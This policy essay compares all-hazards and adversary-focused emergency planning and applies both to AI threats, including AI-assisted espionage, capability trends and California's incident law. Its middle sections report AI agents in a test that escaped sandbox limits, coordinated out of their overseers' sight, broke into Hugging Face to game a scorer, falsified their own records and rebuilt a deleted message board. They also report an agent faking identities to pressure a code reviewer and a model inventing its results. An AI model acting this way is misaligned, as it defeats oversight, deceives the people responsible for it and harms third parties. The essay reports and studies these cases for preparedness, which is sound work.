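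An attacker who studies the defences is not a predictable or recurring disruption. The strategy objects to who pays for disasters, which the government could change without changing any evacuation plan. It discusses adversaries at length, for instance in its passages on cyberattacks and foreign control of infrastructure, but it does not argue that all-hazards planning fails because attackers adapt.

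The White House also treats "all-hazards" and "one-size-fits-all" as nearly the same thing. FEMA's planners never saw a conflict between common functions and attention to risk. In 1996 they described their goal as both risk-based and all-hazard. A county can use one shelter plan for every disaster and still spend most of its mitigation money on floods. The White House's own goal in the strategy is that no "adversary or hazard" should hold America at risk, and it asks states to strengthen mutual aid, which would help with either.

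CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, objects to all-hazards approaches for reasons closer to the critics' case. Its October 2026 strategy gives these approaches lower priority and calls for intelligence-driven defence and for removing adversaries' footholds in critical infrastructure, according to MeriTalk. A foothold is access that an intruder has already gained and can use later, so a defender has to look for a particular opponent. But CISA works mostly on prevention and protection, where GAO's auditors had found the least overlap between attacks and disasters, so its reasons give little support for moving away from common response plans more widely.

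Giving states more responsibility also has different effects for attacks and storms, because each state has a reason to overspend on moving attacks elsewhere. Suppose the two sites in the earlier example are in different states. If A's state builds the barrier, the attacker switches to the neighbour's site. A's state saves 20 a year and the neighbour loses 16, so the country gains only 4. A storm that could hit only A would not create this problem.

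The White House's strategy leaves the federal government responsible for defending the homeland and for events that no state can manage alone, which could cover this case. The White House also promises to share threat information. The Atlantic Council's *National preparedness starts at the state level*, a commentary published before the strategy, warned that governors were already managing complex crises with less federal help, often without being fully included in national strategy and intelligence. Without access to national intelligence, a state can still plan for its own floods but can hardly judge a foreign attacker's intentions.

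### Ranking realistic risks when the attack has no precedent

The administration wants to set priorities from "realistic assessments rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". This sensibly addresses one problem with the national scenarios, which gave officials no way to rank dangers for funding. Every government also has to ignore some imaginable attacks. O'Hanlon's example of Iraq showed that officials can do great harm by treating a possible threat as a real one.

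It is hard to decide what counts as realistic. Suppose the expected cost of a flood is $200 million a year, and an attack nobody has attempted would cost $100 billion. One specialist puts the attack's yearly chance at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000. Its expected cost is $1 billion a year by the first estimate and $10 million by the second, so it could rank well above the flood or far below it. Averaging the two estimates would give the attack a single place on the list, but officials still wouldn't know which specialist was right.

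If "realistic" means that something similar has happened before, the ranking will underrate the attacks that depend most on surprise. In 1999, it would have ranked a suicide hijacking alongside plots that really were fantasies.

If "realistic" means that a known enemy has the motive and could acquire the means, the case for listing the same attack is much stronger, because analysts could have watched for the pilots the plotters still needed. This test would still exclude an attack that depended on technology nobody had, and it does not require anyone to invent a probability.

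The White House does not define "realistic" in the strategy. One sentence in the strategy's conclusion supports the wider meaning by warning against preparing only for a repeat of the most recent disaster. But the emphasis on measurable returns favours well-documented dangers. Officials can show that an investment reduced losses much more easily for a levee than for a defence against an attack that never came.

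Officials cannot set a budget by feasibility alone either, because too many attacks are feasible. They could rank floods and storms by expected loss, and separately judge each defence against attackers by how many feasible attacks it would make harder. Britain did something similar for years in its national risk register, which charted malicious attacks separately from accidents and natural hazards and described them by plausibility instead of likelihood. Officials would still have to use judgement to divide money between the two lists, and keeping the lists separate makes that plain.

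### The unfinished National Risk Register

A risk register is a government's ranked list of the dangers it plans for, with estimates of likelihood and impact. In his 2025 order, Trump gave officials 240 days to coordinate development of a National Risk Register that would quantify "natural and malign risks" to infrastructure and the people who use it. The figures were to guide intelligence agencies, federal budgets, and investment by states and private companies. He wanted a review at least every four years.

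The deadline was 13 November 2025. The strategy of June 2026 still described the register as something to implement and gave no date. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* reports that in late October 2026 CISA committed to analysing infrastructure data to support the White House's work on the register, so it was still in development almost a year after the deadline.

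The register's design matters because Trump wants intelligence agencies to use its figures. These agencies would normally supply the estimates of an attacker's plans. If they also use the register to choose what to watch, a threat with a low score may get little attention and so produce little evidence, which would make the low score look correct. Floods don't have this problem, because river gauges record the water level whatever anyone expects. A review every four years is also slow when an adversary can change targets in a week.

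FEMA's National Risk Index cannot fill the gap because it covers 18 natural hazards, by county and census tract, but no attacks. *FEMA Updates National Risk Index and Transitions Data and Functions* (2025), a notice from NACCHO, the association of local health departments, reports that FEMA moved the data into another planning tool in December 2025. GAO later recommended that FEMA test how sensitive the index was to major changes in its data or methods. In September 2026, GAO reported that the Department of Homeland Security had refused, saying it had no plans to update the data. Local planners therefore had an ageing index of natural hazards, while the promised register of both natural hazards and attacks was still unfinished.

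## Which AI-driven threats involve an adversary

Britain's risk register separated attacks from other hazards. AI-driven threats, the dangers of large-scale harm from AI, include both. An attacker may use an AI system as a tool, the system may fail, or it may itself be the actor.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, sorts the dangers of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from wrong answers to AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks result from the widespread use of AI, and include job losses and damage to people's ability to make their own choices.

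These categories are based on where the harm comes from. A planner also needs to know how the source will respond to defences, and can ask whether it intends harm, whether it observes the defences, and whether it changes its behaviour in response.

The answers affect different decisions. Intent matters to detectives and to anyone trying to deter an attack. If a threat observes the defences, officials have to decide what to keep secret. If it changes its behaviour, they have to revise their risk estimates after each new defence. The answers can differ for a single threat. The makers of WannaCry, a computer worm that disrupted British hospitals in 2017, meant harm, but the worm spread by a fixed routine and did not look for a way round each hospital's defences.

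| Threat | Category | Intends harm? | Observes defences? | Changes its behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People use AI to break into computers or make weapons | Malicious use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An AI model stops working or gives wrong answers | Malfunction | No | No | No |
| An AI agent gets round controls to finish a task | Malfunction | Not evidently | Yes | Yes |
| Employers replace workers with AI | Systemic risk | No | Employers follow laws and taxes | Employers adjust to them |

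An AI agent is a system that can act with little human supervision. Grouping agents with faulty software hides the difference that matters most to a planner, which is whether a threat involves an adversary. Job losses are mainly a problem for economic policy, since they happen slowly and create no disaster site that needs a rescue team.

### People who use AI to attack

In mid-September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that relied on its own model, Claude. The company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The campaign targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

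People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude looked for weaknesses, broke in and sorted the stolen data. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human operator worked for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

The operators persuaded Claude to take part by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences. The intent to harm therefore came from the operators, while Claude did much of the observing and adapting. For a defender, the operators and Claude together are an intelligent adversary, regardless of what intentions, if any, the software had.

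During the campaign, Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is Anthropic's estimate, and the company could see only what happened on its own product.

### More attackers, better ones or faster ones

AI could increase the number of attackers, their skill or their speed, and the evidence is strongest for speed. On 5 November 2026 Microsoft described an AI agent that went from searching for exposed passwords to extracting secrets from a cloud service in five minutes. A security team that took five minutes to answer an alarm would have been too late. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late*, which recounts the case, warns that the five minutes is a single observation and not a typical time.

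Google reported later that month that attackers had used AI to turn a newly released software patch into a working attack, in at least one case without human help. Some of the tools its analysts saw could change tactics in response to the target. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reports that these tools were also easier to spot because they worked fast and left traces.

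The evidence is mixed on whether AI lets less skilled attackers do more. The FBI warned on 13 November that criminals had been using ARTEX, an AI security-testing tool, since at least August. It said the tool let people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but found that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. It also thought that the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Both agencies may be right if AI helps beginners do what typical attackers could already do.

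The number of attackers is hardest to establish, because attacks can increase when the same criminals carry out more of them. South Korea's financial regulator counted 40 hacking incidents at 37 companies in about five weeks that autumn, but the count does not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not. The security firm Infrawatch found ARTEX-like tools on 8,105 computers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Some of those computers may belong to people testing their own systems.

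Switzerland has confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). These cases can't be used to estimate how often such attacks succeed, because victims are more likely to notice and report an attack that worked. Amazon described a campaign against East Asian universities in which some long attempts failed.

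### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

Biological weapons are a harder test of whether AI can replace skill, because an attacker has to do physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests.

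Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), but chance could explain that difference too. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced the likelihood of success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

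The trial was too small to rule out an important effect. The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the central tasks. So few did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. Most importantly, the models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

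The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a larger effect on a different task. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. This does not contradict the trial, because a novice with a good plan can still fail in the lab. The AI group in the trial also got further than the internet group at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

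An international group of experts warned in April 2026 that AI was lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). Their warning is an informed judgement, but repeating the trial with newer models and more participants would give better evidence of how many novices could now do the work.

### Why past attack rates mislead when capability is rising

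AISI measures an AI model's hacking ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, in the time a human expert would need. For example, it estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI thought that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

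The revision makes a large difference to a planner, because AI would take about 31 months to get from 16-minute tasks to four-hour ones at the slower rate and about 18 months at the faster rate. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, beat both trends by a wide margin. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, which would take an expert eight hours or more.

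AISI also runs simulated attacks on company networks. An early version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one with 32 steps. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI as noting that the best models could barely manage beginners' tasks two years earlier. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. But the networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them, so the results do not show how often it would succeed against a company whose staff were trying to stop it.

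Even so, they are a good reason to distrust averages. Suppose that attacks of one kind double every year, from 1 in the first year to 16 in the fifth. The average is about 6 a year, but the next year would bring 32 if the trend continued. The record can be even less useful for an attack that no available model can yet carry out, because it will show no such attacks until a new model makes them possible.

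Unlike target substitution, this problem makes a risk estimate go out of date even if the defender does nothing.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) dealt with 80 nationally significant cyber incidents in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, so it does not treat the past year as a sufficient guide to future risk. In December it wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

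AISI's results are a reason to revise the estimates often, but they do not forecast how many attacks will happen, so planners should not simply replace the average with AISI's doubling time. An attack also requires a motive, and defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* could not determine whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

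### Many services that depend on one model

Some AI-driven threats have no adversary. Suppose ten services in a county, including the emergency call centre, two hospitals and the bus company, each use an AI model to sort requests. Each model is down one day in 100.

If the services use ten unrelated models, three or more will fail on the same day about once in 24 years. If they all use the same model, all ten will fail together on three or four days a year. Service failures average one every ten days in both cases, but the county is less able to cope when they happen together, because a hospital that loses its system can send patients to the other hospital only if that hospital's system is still working.

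Nothing in this example intends harm, observes the defences or responds to them. If five services move to a second supplier, the first model will not fail more often or at a worse time in response. The county can therefore estimate the risk from records of past failures, much as it would for a flood, but it has to update the estimate when the supplier changes the model.

The case also fits two of the experts' categories, since a malfunction becomes a disaster only because so many organisations use the same product. Neighbouring counties may use it too, in which case mutual aid fails as it does in a pandemic, because they all need help at once. A model that gives wrong answers could be worse than one that stops working, because staff who are used to trusting it may take hours to notice the errors.

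An attacker who knew about the shared model could deliberately disable it on the day of a storm or a bombing. The call centre would need the same paper forms and extra staff, but the county could no longer rely on the figure of one day in 100. As with the outages of November 2026, officials might have to restore services before they knew whether the failure was deliberate.

### The Hugging Face incident

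In July 2026 a large group of AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was using the agents to test how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The agents ran with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. They were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they got round both restrictions.

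Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack with a colleague from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

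The agents apparently wanted only to cheat on their assigned tasks, which for many of them were impossible to complete. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. Many already had an answer, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got it. The scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

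OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also traces the behaviour to the tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. OpenAI found that an earlier training run had reinforced complex forms of cheating, and that agents readily adopted goals from one another.

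The agents clearly noticed the controls on them. Some read the published paper about the test, and many looked for ways to falsify the record of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications. The agents also adapted. In early July OpenAI's security staff closed one route and erased the message board without realising its importance. By 8 July agents had created another board. To do this, they needed to know only that there was an obstacle, not that anyone had removed the first board.

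There is much less evidence that the agents wished to do harm. OpenAI said that the models had no malicious intent, and a Hugging Face employee who helped to write his company's account said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). METR found, however, that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined in because they expected it to help the group. A few refused, including one that wrote that the break-in was "clearly unethical" and left.

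This evidence about motive has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to use AI agents, which they say were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They relied heavily on the reasoning that the agents under investigation wrote down as they worked, which may not fully explain what caused the behaviour. They also did not examine whether those agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. Harm therefore did not appear to be the aim in this case, but the finding does not establish what such agents would be willing to do.

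METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In August AISI disclosed that an agent in one of its tests had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented online identities to pressure the person who had to approve the code, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone, according to *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026).

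In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which used evidence published before December 2025, had stated that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. The Hugging Face attack did not meet the report's definition because people regained control, but OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and now considers loss-of-control incidents possible with today's models.

These agents are better described as an adaptive source of harm than as a passive hazard or an intelligent adversary. An adaptive source of harm is anything that changes its behaviour in response to defences, whether or not it intends harm. Bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics are a more familiar example, though they do it blindly and over many generations. Neither of the older models would have prepared a planner well for these agents. A planner who treated them as a passive hazard would have expected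 the repairs of early July to hold. One who treated them as an intelligent adversary would have asked where an attack could do the most damage, and would probably not have picked a website that hosts data for AI researchers.

### Whether to call such agents adversaries

Some people would object to calling these agents adversaries, because an adversary has purposes of its own and the agents were pursuing a test result that their training had taught them to pursue. One of METR's investigators called the incident a "major warning shot" in an essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence. A reader replied that the system might simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, with communicating and hiding information as useful ways to do that. The agents were also not a disciplined force, since they got in each other's way and ignored each other's requests to stop.

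The word could also lead officials to the wrong remedy. OpenAI can retrain its models, remove impossible tasks from a test and reward an agent for reporting that it is stuck. None of these measures would work on al-Qaeda. In experiments after the incident, the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also believes that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The company is judging its own safeguards in hindsight, but engineers can fix the faults it describes.

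A defender has to plan for adaptation whatever its source. Hugging Face could not retrain OpenAI's models, and it had to shut out an intruder that kept trying new routes in its systems. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected its own agents with the attack. During those days Hugging Face had to defend itself without knowing whether a person was directing the attack.

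I find no real conflict between these positions once they are applied to different jobs.

The objection is sound for developers and investigators, who need to find out why the agents behaved as they did, but the reply still holds for the organisation under attack, whether or not anyone uses the word "adversary".

Planners who expect an AI agent to adapt need not copy every measure designed for terrorists. The threat of prison may deter a criminal, but it is unlikely to stop an agent working on a test. An attacker may give up when no remaining target is worth the effort, whereas OpenAI's agents rarely gave up even when their tasks appeared impossible. Guards and barriers around the most valuable targets may also be in the wrong place, because an agent goes wherever it expects to find something useful for its task.

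The distinction will be harder to draw if criminals use agents as persistent as these, which OpenAI expects to become possible as comparable models spread. Suppose a thief tells an agent to obtain one company's customer records, and the agent shuts down a hospital's network in the process because the company and the hospital share a supplier. The thief intended the theft but not the shutdown, so a red team that started from the thief's goal would have had little reason to warn the hospital.

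## What plans for AI emergencies take from each model

A hospital that loses its computer network needs paper records and extra staff, whether the cause was a thief, a faulty update or an AI agent. Someone also has to find the cause and stop it before it reaches other hospitals. All-hazards planners are practised at helping hospitals cope with the loss, but most proposals for AI emergencies are about finding and stopping the cause.

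### Proposals from researchers

Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, examined whether the US government could detect and respond to AI-related threats to national security, including loss of control. They drew on counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic preparedness, because specialists in those fields also prepare for threats without knowing their exact form or timing. This early work borrowed from more than one model, since terrorists and hackers are intelligent adversaries, while a virus adapts only by mutating.

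*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) starts from consequences, as an all-hazards planner would. It defines an AI catastrophe as death, injury or loss of property on the scale of a major natural disaster, with at least dozens of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. China uses a similar standard for the most severe tier of its natural disaster plan. The definition helps officials decide how much relief to prepare, but it applies only to events that have already done great damage. The paper also describes the danger of an AI evading its creators' control and acquiring resources, which could go on for some time before anyone was hurt.

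RAND, a US research organisation, published a proposal that starts from the AI system itself. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) divide the work into detection, escalation and containment, and find gaps in each:

- **Detection:** Specialists do not agree on which abilities could lead to loss of control or on the best warning signs. Developers do most of the testing themselves, and a model may behave differently in a test.
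- **Escalation:** There is no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.
- **Containment:** Firewalls and malware detection are necessary but may not be enough, especially if the system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices.

The missing threshold is the most serious of these gaps for an emergency planner. For a river flood, officials can agree in advance to evacuate a street when the water reaches a certain height. For AI, they might agree to act as soon as an agent enters a computer outside its test, but an agent that falsified its own records could hide the intrusion. Somani and colleagues recommend regular exercises, a shared definition of loss of control and better tracking of computing resources. They also want governments to consider making incident reports mandatory.

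Gruetzemacher (2026) divides the management of a loss-of-control incident into response (containing and neutralising the system) and resilience (preparing infrastructure and institutions to withstand the damage). This resembles the 1990s split between crisis management and consequence management, and could have the same weakness. Hospitals might need help while engineers were still searching for copies of the system, which would leave no natural point for one team to hand over to the other.

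*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) focuses on "indications and warning", the intelligence practice behind the 9/11 Commission's advice to list signs of an attack and look for them. Developers have an advantage over the intelligence agencies of 2001 because they can record much of what an AI agent does on their own computers, but they still need someone who understands the records. OpenAI's security staff did not realise the importance of the message board that the company's agents were using before the Hugging Face attack, and erased it.

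*The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, by an emergency humanitarian worker, is the proposal closest to all-hazards planning. The writer asks who would declare an international AI emergency, who would speak to the public while many false messages were circulating, and who would keep governments in contact if their normal lines were compromised. Emergency planners already write annexes on public information and communications. Deciding who declares the emergency is harder, because an AI incident may have no obvious location.

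### California's reporting law

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents to an all-hazards agency, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also deals with wildfires and earthquakes. The law covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

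The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

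California Assembly staff summarise a bill's definition of a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at 100 deaths.

Developers must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), however, the urgent report goes to the "appropriate authorities", which could be the police, so Cal OES might hear of the most dangerous incidents second-hand. The larger developers must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of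 a year's revenue for any of these larger developers.

Cal OES can pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before it does, it must strongly consider trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security (text of the law, CounselStack). The public cannot obtain the reports under the state's records law. From 2027 the office must publish anonymised totals each year, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Secrecy hides weaknesses from attackers, but it also means that a hospital or a neighbouring state won't learn about a danger from a report unless an official decides to pass it on.

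Cal OES appears to have published no count of the reports it has received. Developers did not have to report the year's best-known incident, the Hugging Face attack. Jonathan Snow, who runs the office's homeland security division, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The Institute for Law & AI similarly concluded that the attack did not fit three of the law's four categories of reportable incident, and doubted that it met every condition of the fourth. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed breakouts of their own, which did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

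The first three categories require harm before anyone has to report. That rule would suit floods, because a state can safely ignore a flood that damages nothing. But when the source of harm can adapt, a harmless break-in may be the best available warning of a worse one. The fourth category comes closer to covering such warnings, but it applies only to deception of the developer, so an agent that openly broke into another company's computers could fall outside it.

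A shorter deadline would solve only part of the problem. If the law had applied, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report, or until 22 July under a 48-hour limit that advisers later proposed. Both periods start on 20 July, when the company linked its agents to the attack. A deadline that starts when the developer discovers the incident, however short, could not have helped Hugging Face in the four days before 20 July.

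Members of the public as well as developers can submit reports through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page. If a victim described an intrusion and a developer described strange behaviour by its agents, someone at the office could connect the two. That would require technically skilled staff, and both sides would have to report incidents well below the present threshold. *Trust but Verify (2026)*, a Carnegie Endowment study of the law, lists how to triage incident information among the choices California still has to make. One of its writers now works at Cal OES, which receives the reports, and another at Anthropic, an AI developer.

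Cal OES put the reporting portal in its cybersecurity centre, which the Governor of California (2026) describes as the state's hub for cyber threat intelligence. A separate law, *Government Code section 11549.65* (Public.Law), requires the office to analyse, as appropriate, how generative AI might threaten critical infrastructure, including through mass-casualty events. AI reports therefore go to people experienced in monitoring attackers, within an agency that can also organise shelters and medical help. This arrangement is sensible if the centre warns the rest of the agency in time.

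### The proposal for a shutdown power

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom asked Cal OES and the Government Operations Agency how the state could require an AI "kill switch" and widen incident reporting to cover loss of control. He had vetoed a bill with a similar requirement in 2024 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

In November, the advisers recommended more incident reporting, the 48-hour deadline, and a test of whether each large developer can shut down its models, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They also proposed letting state officials order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to act.

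Under the proposal described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, an order would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. It would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. Cal OES would then investigate and update the state's safety guidance. California has no power to issue such orders today. The legislature could take up the proposal from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on it.

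A shutdown order could cause an emergency. In the earlier example of ten county services that share one AI model, the order would stop all of them at once. The officials who issued it would need a list of essential services that used the model, and those services would need time to switch to manual procedures. The requirement to use the least restrictive measure may help, because officials could, for instance, cut off the model's access to outside computers but let it keep sorting emergency calls.

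An attacker might also try to provoke a shutdown. If he could make a widely used model appear to be out of control, the state would shut it down and disable the county's services that rely on it. Officials therefore need a quick way to check the evidence, although a real loss of control might not leave time to check. A shutdown order to the developer would also do little about copies of the model that an agent or a thief had already placed elsewhere.

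Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. He called the attack one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had found. The suit may make developers more careful, but it could also make them slower to volunteer information during an emergency.

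### Who would lead a federal response

Suppose AI agents escape from a developer in California and disable hospital computers in Ohio. Under Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 41, the FBI would pursue the attacker and CISA would help the hospitals. But the attacker would be the developer's own product, and the developer's engineers would have the records and perhaps the means to stop it. The directive assumes that the people who can end an attack are opposed to the people trying to end it, but in this case both might work for the developer.

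The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated AI incidents mainly as an extension of cyber incidents. It directed the government's standards body to help incident response teams prepare for AI and called for additions to CISA's existing playbooks. This approach resembles a hazard annex and saves officials from building a new organisation. The Future Society, a non-profit, objects that "reporting is not response" and that no federal plan governs what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. Revised playbooks would help the hospitals in Ohio, but they would not establish who could order the developer to act.

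The federal steps of autumn 2026 have not clearly settled this either. In late September President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a safety accord. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a set of voluntary standards that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". Such controls might prevent an escape, but a voluntary promise does not give any agency the right to take over if the controls fail.

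In October Trump chose his intelligence director, Jay Clayton, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton would be well placed to advise the president in an AI crisis, but he does not command rescue or relief in any of his posts. The administration had also announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Either government could use it to explain that a runaway system was not a deliberate attack, if its own officials had already worked out whose system it was.

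In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants play the president's senior national security advisers and recommend a response to an acute crisis. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system that could do most intellectual work as well as people. The exercises are useful practice for dealing with China or a developer that refuses to cooperate. They leave out the county official who has to find out why ambulances are not arriving and may need an answer before the advisers have met.

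The president and the states also disagree about who should regulate AI. Trump signed an executive order in 2025 meant to block state AI safety laws, so a California shutdown order might start a dispute with the federal government during an emergency.

### Common consequences in Britain

Britain has kept all-hazards planning as its general approach. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) says that the country prepares for the "common consequences" of many risks, such as disruption to essential services, whatever their cause. The government keeps stockpiles and expert response teams for use in any emergency.

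The register has 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. Terrorist attacks, cyberattacks and floods appear on the same chart, with the same five-point scales for likelihood and impact. But officials estimate the likelihood of malicious risks over two years and that of all other risks over five years, because malicious threats can change much more quickly.

The different periods make the chart easy to misread. An attack with a 12 per cent chance in two years falls in the same band, 5 to 25 per cent, as a flood with a 12 per cent chance in five years. If the attack's annual chance stayed constant, it would have a 27 per cent chance over five years and belong in the highest band. The officials reasonably avoid that calculation because they do not expect the chance to stay constant. But a local planner comparing the two risks on the chart still needs to know that they are measured over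 different periods.

AI appears in the guide mostly as a chronic risk, which erodes the economy, security or way of life over many years, like climate change. Officials assess chronic risks separately and must show how they affect sudden emergencies. The guide's example is that AI makes cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. The register also has new entries for an attack on data infrastructure, an accidental disruption of it, and a digital resilience failure based on the worldwide computer outage of July 2024. Officials thus assess attacks and accidents separately but can prepare for both with the same backup systems.

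The guide does not mention an AI system that escapes human control. A sudden escape would not fit its definition of a chronic risk, and officials would have trouble deciding whether to classify it as malicious or accidental. They would assess the risk over two years if they called it malicious and over five if they called it an accident. The Hugging Face agents showed little sign of malice but changed their methods within days. A better rule would be to base the period on how quickly the danger can change, whether or not anyone intends harm.

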